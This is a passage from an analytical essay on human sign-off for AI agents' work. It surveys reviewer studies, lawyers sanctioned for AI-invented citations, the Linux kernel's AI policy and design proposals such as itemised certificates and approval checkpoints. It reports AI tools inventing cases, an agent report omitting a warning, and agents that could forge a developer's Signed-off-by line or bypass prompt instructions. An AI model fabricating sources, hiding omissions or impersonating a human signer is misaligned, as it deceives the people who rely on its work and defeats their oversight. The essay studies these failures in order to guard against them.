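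Eight people is a tiny sample, and the researchers were testing their own product. The 20 unmatched problems may also include real faults that nobody had planted. But laziness or a shortage of time can't easily explain a gap of 14 to one, because both groups had one hour.

The researchers also gave a similar task to AI auditors. They took 50 claims from an agent's research, falsified 25 of them, and scored the auditors using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding false claims without flagging true ones. The best auditor also needed the full records. It scored 0.965 with them but 0.268 with the report alone, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have got by calling every claim false. In a less organised set of records from another agent, all three auditors failed to notice that the report had left out a warning about how the agent had tested its results. The evidence was in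 the records but scattered across several experiments.

Showing reviewers the sources behind an AI's answer can also lead them to accept a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then looked at an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 if no source seemed to support the AI, and only eight times out of 23 if at least one did.

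These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the drainage agents' *evidence package*, the records and calculations they hand over with the design, could have the same effect. If the agents cite the developer's land-use plan for the 30% figure, an engineer who would have questioned the number alone may accept it without opening the plan.

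Professionals can find errors when that is their task. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports to log errors rather than to issue the reports. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports where researchers had planted one or two, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven, though some of the logged errors may not have been planted ones. In 32 readings of reports without planted errors, they logged only three errors in total.

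AI can share some of this work. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging the code into the product. It missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, so people and AI overlook partly different bugs.

### Taking the blame

A signature from someone with no time or means to check may still protect the company that relies on it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed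 sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors, and less of it was about the cockpit automation that had left them little to do before the emergency.

The consulting firm in the drainage example could use its engineer as a crumple zone. The firm sets the target of 40 designs a week, but the engineer loses the licence when a basement floods. A harsher penalty would shift more of the blame onto the engineer without making the designs safer. The comparison with the pilots is limited because they had only minutes and could not decline the problem, while an engineer can put a design aside for a few days.

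*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do the overseeing these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make things worse, because they legitimise systems the public might otherwise reject and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision at all and that the proposed oversight works in tests.

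In the drainage example, Green's worry is that the city would never accept 60 pages directly from a group of agents, but does accept them with an engineer's seal. If the engineer couldn't check the pages, the seal left the city worse off, because without it the city would have known to check them itself. This seems right about signatures given at 1.2 seconds apiece, but it is less convincing for work that someone can redo. Many of the algorithms that worry Green predict things no official can look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas an engineer can check the paved area used in the drainage design against a drawing.

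Defenders of sign-off can also reply that a signer who may refuse can stop bad work without finding the fault in it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States. She didn't know the drug caused birth defects, but she thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company. The FDA still hadn't approved the drug when news of the birth defects arrived. Kelsey only had to recognise that evidence was missing, which is often easier than spotting an error. Similarly, the engineer who seals four designs and leaves the other 36 unsealed keeps about 1.8 serious errors a week off building sites without opening their files, but also holds up about 34 sound designs.

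The reply works only for signers who know that they don't know. Chanda's doctors mostly saw no reason to reject a wrong answer when it came with a plausible source. The reply also assumes that the employer will tolerate refusals, and an employer that sends out monthly scorecards may not. The records would show how free signers really are to refuse. An engineer who seals 40 designs a week seals about 2,000 a year, and if 5% of the agents' designs have a serious error, about 100 of those should have been sent back. If the engineer has never sent one back, either the agents are much better than that or the engineer isn't really free to refuse.

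## Lawyers and programmers who already sign for AI output

Few people outside the consulting firm would ever learn how many designs its engineer had sent back, but lawyers' court filings get more public scrutiny. When lawyers file AI-written briefs, their opponents have every reason to look for mistakes, and a judge who finds one often publishes the details. A made-up case is about the easiest error to catch because anyone can search for it, and the signature shows who is responsible. If putting a licence at risk makes anyone check AI output, it should make these lawyers check theirs.

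### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every written filing. Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* reproduces the four things the lawyer certifies by presenting the paper to the court:

- The lawyer has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- The legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it.
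- The factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- The denials of the other side's claims rest on evidence, or reasonably on a lack of information.

Like the drainage engineer, the lawyer certifies all this only to the best of their knowledge and belief. But Rule 11 requires that belief to follow "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who never looked up the cited cases couldn't truthfully sign.

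A judge may impose only the penalty needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing again. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, so a lawyer whose opponent spots a fake case can sometimes avoid sanctions by removing it. The judge can still impose them without being asked. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. People without a lawyer sign for themselves and certify the same four things.

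Federal appeals courts have their own signature rule. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a bad brief, not when they draft it, and that how they drafted it generally doesn't matter. By signing, a lawyer attests that they have reviewed the filing and answer for its accuracy, which in the court's view means reading every authority it cites.

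This is less strict than NSPE's rule for engineers. A lawyer may accept a finished draft from an unlicensed assistant or a language model, as long as the lawyer then reads the cases and makes the work their own. Late review is less risky for lawyers than for engineers, because each citation in a brief directs the reviewer to the evidence for or against it. Nothing in the drainage design links the 30% figure to the right drawing.

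England has no exact counterpart to Rule 11. Pleadings there carry a signed "statement of truth", but it covers the facts, and often the client signs it. A lawyer's duty to get the law right comes mainly from the professional codes, which forbid misleading the court.

### From Mata to Ayinde

In the best-known case, a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. One of his lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. That lawyer wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague signed the brief, without reading the decisions it cited. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up.

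In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" ties the fault to the second item in Rule 11. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that appeals courts now quote the remark to other lawyers.

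The leading English ruling dealt with two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister representing a man seeking housing from the London Borough of Haringey cited five nonexistent decisions. Ritchie (2025), the judge who heard that claim, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor whose client was suing a Qatari bank relied on the client's own legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

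The High Court held in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The hearing focused on whether to start contempt of court proceedings, according to *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) by Kingsley Napley, the law centre's solicitors. The judges found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any. They referred her and the solicitor to their regulators, and warned that other lawyers might not be treated as leniently.

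Lawyers have continued to bring AI errors into court. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026)). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search (quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026)). A lawyer who searches the web may therefore rely on AI without choosing to.

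In one of the Bureau's cases, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A court can check a precedent by looking it up, but it can't check a mother's account of her feelings that way, so it relies on her having chosen the words.

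### The penalties of 2026

The two lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, worked at a California immigration firm where unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. The firm banned AI and told the writers to check their own citations. Sethi signed the briefs. In their defence, he and Rounds said that they "do not normally vet citations", which the court called an extraordinary confession.

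Sethi's opening brief cited two cases that did not exist. The opposing government lawyers failed to flag them. Rounds found them while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors". Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that somebody might have. Their clients won the appeal, but the court fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended both from practising before it for six months.

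The suspension was a heavier penalty than the fine. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals extended Sethi's suspension to cover practice before the Board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security, which is probably where most of an immigration lawyer's work is. Sethi argued that the suspension would hurt his clients, but the Board found this speculative.

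Other judges went further:

- In Mississippi, both sides of a fee dispute filed invented citations. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years, the law firm Steptoe reports.
- A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, and in October ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
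- In Oregon, a lawsuit produced the largest sum Vaquill found against an American lawyer, $110,204, in orders from December 2025 and March 2026.
- In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. Asked for copies, she sent the judge 1,395 pages that did not include them (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)).

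The Ohio lawyer had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments, so the fake cases alone might have brought a lighter punishment. She had agreed to pay a $7,500 penalty at $250 a month but had made no payments by her disciplinary hearing. Another fine is useless against someone like that, but a court can still take away the licence.

*UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) describes an English case in which a lawyer on the register of foreign lawyers defended himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, after a conviction for employing someone who had no right to work in the UK. He used AI to draft his answer, which contained false citations. When the regulator pointed them out, he sent an email explaining them, also drafted with AI, which contained more. The tribunal struck him off in September and said the false citations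 would have justified this even without the conviction.

He had an unusually strong motive to check, because his registration was already at stake and his reader was the regulator. He said he was used to working under supervision and hadn't known that AI invents cases. If that is true, more fear of the consequences wouldn't have helped, because he didn't know the cases might be fake. But by the time he sent the email, he could hardly have claimed not to know that AI invents cases.

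### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

Checking that a cited case exists takes very little time. Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, has a free page that shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Developers can also use its software to check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million.

One explanation is that the signer often isn't the person who did the research. This was true in *Mata*, in *LNU v. Blanche*, and in a Delaware case that Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes. Many US courts require lawyers from other states to work with a local one, who may know little about the case. The Delaware judge found that all three lawyers had broken the professional rules, but sanctioned all except the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors.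 This seems fair to him, but it also gives other local lawyers a partial excuse when a draft arrives late. An engineering board would probably call the arrangement plan stamping.

Habit may explain some of the rest. Richmond (2025) writes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers sign so many papers they often don't consider what the signature means.

The usual penalty is also small. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in the main database of such cases. Only 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Checking a brief that cites 20 cases costs $100 if each case takes a minute to look up and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. If 5% of AI-assisted briefs contain a fake case and courts notice half of them, a lawyer who skips the check and pays $3,000 whenever caught loses an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75 per brief. On these invented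 odds, the fine alone doesn't justify the check.

The threat to the licence changes the result. About one in five of the 587 entries involved a professional sanction. If a sanction costs a lawyer $50,000 in lost work, it adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $250 to the expected penalty, and the search is clearly worth doing. But reading the 20 cases at 15 minutes each would cost $1,500, far more than these penalties justify. The threat of punishment may therefore be enough to make lawyers search for the cases, but not to make them read what they find.

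A search only shows that a case exists. Hicks lists three errors it misses: a real case that doesn't support the point, a real case that a later court has overturned, and an argument that gives away something the client needed. The Ninth Circuit thinks inaccurate descriptions of real cases may be more dangerous than fake cases in the long run, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that tested Westlaw and Lexis research tools in 2024 and found that 17% to 33% of answers were false or unsupported. Current tools are probably better, but a misdescribed case still looks like ordinary legal writing.

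Courts also punish lawyers more for being dishonest about an error than for the carelessness that caused it. The Ninth Circuit suggested that Sethi and Rounds might have received a lighter penalty if they had admitted the AI use and apologised straight away. This policy gets errors out of the record quickly, which helps the other side a lot. It also means that a lawyer who never checks AI output, but confesses promptly when caught, risks much less than the suspensions in the headlines suggest.

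The New York order may encourage more checking than a bigger fine would, because it awarded money to the people who found the fake citations. Opponents who expect to recover their costs have a reason to look up every citation. But the Mississippi case shows the limits of relying on opponents, since both sides were using AI and neither had checked its own brief.

Some courts have responded by asking for another signed statement. One US state changed its rules in 2026 to make filers verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court in the South, considered a special certificate for AI but rejected it. A specific statement might remind a lawyer to check the citations, but a lawyer who signs Rule 11's certification without thinking could do the same with this one.

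### What 2,334 cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has tracked these decisions since April 2025. The total was 712 in December 2025, when five or six new ones were arriving each day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By late November 2026 it was 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The quarterly count for 2026 fell from 462 cases to 435 and then 376. The fourth quarter has 117 so far and would end at about 200 at that pace. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall is probably due to delays in recording. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow as more cases are found.

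The total also leaves out a good deal. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. The database doesn't include fake cases that nobody noticed or that the lawyer quietly withdrew.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. If courts received 100,000 AI-assisted filings in that time, they caught invented material in 1.4% of them, which would be alarming. If they received ten million, the share falls to an excellent 0.014%. We can't tell from the database which is closer. The number of filings is presumably large, since a survey Hicks cites found that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work.

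Vaquill found 361 US entries involving lawyers in 2026 up to mid-October, against 207 in all of 2025. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 2026 figure is roughly one entry for every 3,600 of them. Many of those lawyers never go to court, but the figure fits Charlotin's view that there aren't many cases, all things considered. The threat of sanctions may be working on nearly all lawyers, with the database recording only the exceptions.

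Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves, who had no licence to lose. The proportion is similar in the UK. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Many of the incidents came from employment tribunals, where people often appear without a lawyer.

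These shares suggest that people without lawyers are probably over-represented among the fakes, but they don't show that licensing makes lawyers more careful. People without lawyers seem to be a minority in US federal civil cases, where the courts' own count found that at least one side lacked a lawyer in about 27% of cases from 2000 to 2019. But the database also covers state courts, where far more people represent themselves, and those people may use AI more because they can't afford anything else. Lawyers also have legal training and paid research tools. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if the licence itself has no effect. Lee warns against using his figures to compare error rates between groups, and the same caution applies here.

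### Clause by clause through Signed-off-by

Programmers have signed for one another's work for decades, mostly without a licence. The best-known example is Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Thousands of people submit changes, called patches, and experienced developers called maintainers decide which to accept. Each patch must end with a line that reads "Signed-off-by", followed by the contributor's name and email address.

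The line dates from 2004. The year before, a company called SCO had sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted a record of where each piece of code came from. Anyone who adds the line agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which has four clauses. They must satisfy one of the first three and accept the fourth.

| Clause | What the contributor certifies | How it fits code from an AI agent |
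|---|---|---|
| (a) | I created at least part of this and have the right to submit it under the file's licence | Doubtful if the contributor only typed a request |
| (b) | It builds on earlier work which, as far as I know, has a suitable open-source licence that lets me submit it | The contributor usually can't tell what earlier code the model drew on |
| (c) | Another person who certified one of these clauses gave it to me, and I have not changed it | An agent is not a person |
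| (d) | I accept that the contribution and my sign-off are public and that the project will keep them indefinitely | No difficulty |

None of the clauses concerns whether the code works, so a contributor can truthfully sign for a patch that crashes, much as a notary can truthfully certify the signature on a fraudulent contract. The kernel has a separate line, "Reviewed-by", for someone who has examined a patch and believes it is sound, though even that reviewer expressly does not guarantee that it will work.

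Agents' code is therefore hard to certify even with this modest certificate. Clause (b) has the same weakness as the drainage engineer's form, because a contributor who knows nothing about where a model's code came from won't know of any problem with its licence.

### The kernel's rule for agents

At their annual maintainers' meeting in 2025, kernel developers agreed on a policy for AI. Kernel developer Sasha Levin wrote it up as a section of the project's main introductory file (Levin, in *README*). Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer, worried that such material would grow and crowd a file meant for people. Levin moved the details elsewhere and left a short notice for any language model that might read the file. Corbet said he would apply the change if nobody objected, and later reported that nobody had.

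*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it meets the licence terms, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the code.

The kernel's policy requires more than the signature certifies. A contributor who signs agents' code without reading it has broken the policy but may not have made a false statement, because the certificate of origin doesn't include a claim to have read the code. An engineer who sealed work without reading it would have lied about being in charge of that work. If kernel developers wanted the signature to cover review, they would have to change what it certifies or ask contributors to add a separate line about review.

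The ban also works only if the agent and its user obey it. A Signed-off-by line is plain text, and the standard tool for recording changes adds one if the command includes the option "-s". An agent working on a developer's computer could use that option, and the result would look exactly like the developer's own signature.

Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis software. This goes further than most professional rules. NSPE's ethics board found no general duty to tell clients about AI use, and the Ninth Circuit expects disclosure mainly when something has gone wrong. The kernel's records are public and searchable, so if one version of a model turned out to make a particular mistake, developers could find the patches it had helped with, except where contributors hadn't disclosed its use.

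In 2025, before the policy existed, Levin told a conference that a language model had entirely written one of his patches, which was already in the kernel. He had reviewed and tested it. Readers then noticed that the model had silently dropped a small setting that affects performance. The maintainer who accepted the patch hadn't known that a model wrote it, and said he would have looked more closely if he had. The mistake was minor, but both experts missed it when they looked at the patch, which is a decent argument for the Assisted-by line.

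### What a programmer can lose

Most programmers have no licence. NCEES, the council of US engineering boards, offered a licensing exam in software engineering but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. A kernel contributor who signs for AI output therefore risks losing the maintainers' trust rather than a licence.

Losing the maintainers' trust can have serious consequences. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota revealed that they had sent the Linux kernel deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, banned contributions from the whole university and proposed removing about 190 of its earlier patches until someone had rechecked them. He did this within weeks, without a court or licensing board.

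A developer with 15 years of accepted patches has a lot of trust to lose, and like Williamson's hostage, nobody else can use or sell it. A newcomer has no trust to lose, so someone who sends 50 patches from an agent without reading them, and is then ignored, can come back with another email address. Maintainers already protect themselves by checking strangers' work more closely, but that takes time, and agents have left them with less of it. A licensing board at least makes newcomers put years of training at stake before they sign anything.

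### The dispute at Amazon

Inside a company, programmers risk their jobs instead. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was adding a layer of approval in response to a series of outages (summarised in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's technology, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

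Amazon denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed such a sign-off. It said that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. It described the meeting where the matter came up as a regular weekly review. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a manager can propose a rule that the company never adopts. But they don't establish that Amazon requires senior sign-off or that AI-written code caused the outages.

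The reported rule is still worth examining because it is the obvious one for a company to try. Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for five colleagues, each of whom makes four a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Those 20 reviews take six hours and 40 minutes. If AI doubles the number of changes, they take more than 13 hours a day. The senior engineer, like the drainage engineer, then has more work to review than time to review it. Amazon had cut 16,000 jobs that January, which probably made extra reviewers harder to find.

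A senior engineer would also see only the finished change, while the junior colleague who prompted the AI knows what they asked for and what it tried first. If the colleague checks less carefully because someone senior will review the change, and the senior engineer assumes the colleague has already checked it, the change could get less scrutiny with two signatures than with one.

### Which signer has more reason to check

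| | Lawyer in a US federal court | Linux contributor | Company programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature or approval asserts | A reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law | The right to submit the code | Whatever the employer's policy says |
| Who looks for errors | The opponent and the judge | Maintainers, automated tests, users | Colleagues, automated tests, customers |
| When an error shows | Weeks or months for a fake case, perhaps never for a subtle one | Minutes to years | Often within hours if it breaks something |
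| What the signer risks | Money and the right to practise | The maintainers' trust | Standing or a job |

Lawyers have the most to lose, and some of them still don't check AI output. We can't tell from this whether programmers check more or less, because there are no comparable error rates for the two groups. Programmers do have an advantage unrelated to signatures, because they can run code before anyone relies on it and often undo a bad change within minutes of finding it. Amazon's shoppers noticed within a day that they couldn't check out. But some errors, especially security holes, stay hidden for years, and with those programmers have little advantage over anyone else.

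Like a lawyer, the drainage engineer could lose a licence, but no opponent reads the 60 pages looking for mistakes. The city can't test the culvert before the concrete sets, or change it afterwards without digging up the road.

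## How sign-off on agent work could be designed

Errors in a drainage design must be caught before the engineer seals the plan, because hardly anyone will look for them afterwards. A city, a licensing board or a consulting firm could change what the engineer signs, what they receive, how many designs they get each week, and who checks the work afterwards. Nobody has tested most of these changes on agents' work, so the evidence for them comes mainly from other professions and a few recent pilots.

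### A certificate that lists the checks

On the city's form, the engineer states that the plan is correct to the best of their knowledge, but a reader can't tell which parts the engineer checked. The engineer could attach a longer certificate to the seal, such as this one, whose details are invented.

| | What the engineer certifies |
|---|---|
| Involvement | I wrote the agents' instructions. I approved the basin map and runoff coefficients before the agents sized any pipes. I spent 11 hours on this design. |
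| Recomputed | I measured the paved area of all six basins on the developer's land-use plan. The agents had 30% for the whole site, and I corrected it to 50%. I recalculated every basin's 100-year flow in separate software, and the agents' revised flows were within 3% of mine. |
| Sampled | I picked 30 of the 212 pipes at random and compared their size and slope with my flows. One was too small because the agents had used the wrong slope for its street, so I checked the other 13 pipes in that street. |
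| Taken from others | I used the county's rainfall table and the federal soil map without checking them. Nobody dug test pits. |
| Not examined | The cost estimate, the planting plan, and the layouts that the agents considered and rejected. |

A city official could read this in two minutes and ask for test pits. It would also be harder to sign dishonestly. An engineer who never opened the land-use plan can sign the present form without saying so, but here they would have to invent a measurement that a board could disprove with a ruler.

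An engineer might let agents write the certificate and then sign it without reading it, as can happen with a sworn statement. Engineers might also move everything difficult into the last row. The city could discourage this by listing the items an engineer must recompute and rejecting plans without them. But someone would have to keep the list current, and engineers would probably check little beyond what is on it.

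The certificate also can't narrow what the seal covers. An engineer who seals the plan still claims to have been in responsible charge of it, so the "not examined" row can include only things that the seal doesn't cover. I expect honest engineers to benefit from filling in the certificate, since it takes them ten minutes and distinguishes them from people who didn't look, though some lawyers would advise their clients to write down as little as possible.

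### What a proof checker leaves to the signer

Mathematicians can already write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check them. Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lecture 14* (2026) that Lean has a small trusted core, the kernel, which checks proofs from sources that nobody needs to trust. The kernel rejects an invalid step whether a professor or an agent wrote it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can verify every result personally.

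A person who signs for a checked proof only has to vouch that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. This can save a lot of reading. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). At one line a second, reading it would take about 3,600 hours. The theorem itself can be stated in one line: if *n* is a whole number above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>*.

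The claims in most research papers are harder to translate, because they depend on long chains of definitions. It's also easy to make mistakes in Lean. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which can't be negative. A theorem about numbers that are both above 5 and below 3 is true whatever it concludes, because no such numbers exist. Lean would accept a proof of it, and only a person who read the statement would notice the problem.

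On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. For those 325 or so, a mathematician signing off can read the formal statement and its definitions and leave the argument to the proof checker Lean. For the other 400 or so, someone has to follow the argument line by line. Lean would catch a sign error in a proof, but the signer would have to spot one in the formal statement.

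Lean also can't judge whether a paper gives proper credit. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its earlier results. That promise comes from the company rather than a named mathematician, and it covers only correctness.

The signer also relies on the checker. Trail of Bits found a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked. The bug was later patched, but a careful certificate would still name the version of Lean and, ideally, a second checker written by other people.

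Hydrology has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can prove that a soil map is right. But ordinary software could recompute every flow and pipe size from the stated inputs, and the engineer would sign for the inputs and the list of requirements. If that replaced nine hours of a ten-hour check, one engineer could properly check 40 designs a week. This estimate is optimistic, because some of those nine hours go on judgements such as whether an overflowing pond would drain towards a school.

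### Signing the inputs first

The engineer could also sign for the inputs before the agents start. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a similar practice at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that sets which employee records it may use, the contribution rates, and the most it may pay out in total.

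The drainage engineer could measure each basin's paved share and sign a sheet listing the values, and the firm could lock the agents' software to them. The agents then couldn't use the incorrect 30% unless the engineer had measured wrongly. A good check would include this measurement anyway. Doing it first gives the engineer real input before the documents are complete, as NCEES requires.

Agents will still make decisions that nobody listed beforehand. For these, IMDA tells organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, or when an agent does something unusual, like choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For high-risk actions, the approver might have to justify the decision in writing. IMDA prefers to build these checkpoints into the system, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.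 If the supervisor is unreachable, the system should refuse the action.

If agents stopped for approval too often, people would rubber-stamp their requests. Dayos, a software company in Singapore, limits these stops by scoring each type of IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Agents handle 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. Agents don't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

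By Dayos's test, a drainage decision is harmless during the weeks it exists only on a screen, but becomes nearly permanent within an afternoon, when the concrete sets. So the engineer may need only a few checkpoints during the design, but should have a mandatory one before anyone orders pipes.

### Evidence that the engineer can use

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that leave out long logs and raw data but include useful extras, such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. These suit a busy approver, but reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent experiment did far better with the agent's full records and a tool to search them. At each stop, the engineer could therefore get a one-page summary linked to the full, searchable records. The summary should begin with the numbers that affect the design most and link each to the drawing it came from.

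Someone also has to make sure that the summary is true. CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language before a user approves them. In one example, it states that a backup will not modify the original database. This is helpful, but the explanation comes from the same system whose command needs approval. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

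The engineer could avoid some of this influence by measuring the paved area on the bare drawing and entering a figure before seeing the agents' figure. If the two differ by 20 percentage points, the software stops the job. The software should also keep the engineer's first figure for a later auditor, because experts in the pathology experiment sometimes abandoned correct estimates after seeing an AI's. Checking the four or five most important inputs this way takes little time, but checking all 6,000 figures in the report would probably take about as much work as redoing the design.

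### Time, caps and refusals

An engineer with 40 designs due by Friday will skip most of the checking. The bluntest remedy is to limit how many designs an engineer can seal. If a full check takes ten hours, a board could let each engineer seal four agent-made designs a week. This limit would be easy to enforce because cities keep the sealed plans. But the same limit would apply to a 2,000-house subdivision and a small car park, and an engineer could still seal all four designs on Monday morning without reading them.

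A weekly cap on hours would account for differences in the size of designs. If engineers state on each certificate how long they spent, a board could query anyone whose certificates add up to more than 50 hours in a week. Engineers could still lie about their hours, but they could no longer claim ten hours on each of 40 designs in a week without being queried.

IMDA suggests watching how approvers behave. It treats a low *override rate*, the share of agent actions that humans reject or change, as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and very fast responses as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue. A month is too short to judge the override rate. On the earlier figures, an engineer who fully checks four designs a week should send back about eight a year. By chance, that engineer would reject nothing in about half of all months, but in only about one year in 3,500. Once engineers know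 about the measure, though, they can raise their override rate by sending back a few sound designs for trivial reasons.

A simpler reform is for the developer to pay the engineer by the hour, whether or not the engineer signs. The engineer would then not lose that job's pay by refusing, but the developer may still take the next project elsewhere. Similarly, an employer could promise not to punish refusals and then promote someone else, and it would be hard to prove that the refusal was the reason.

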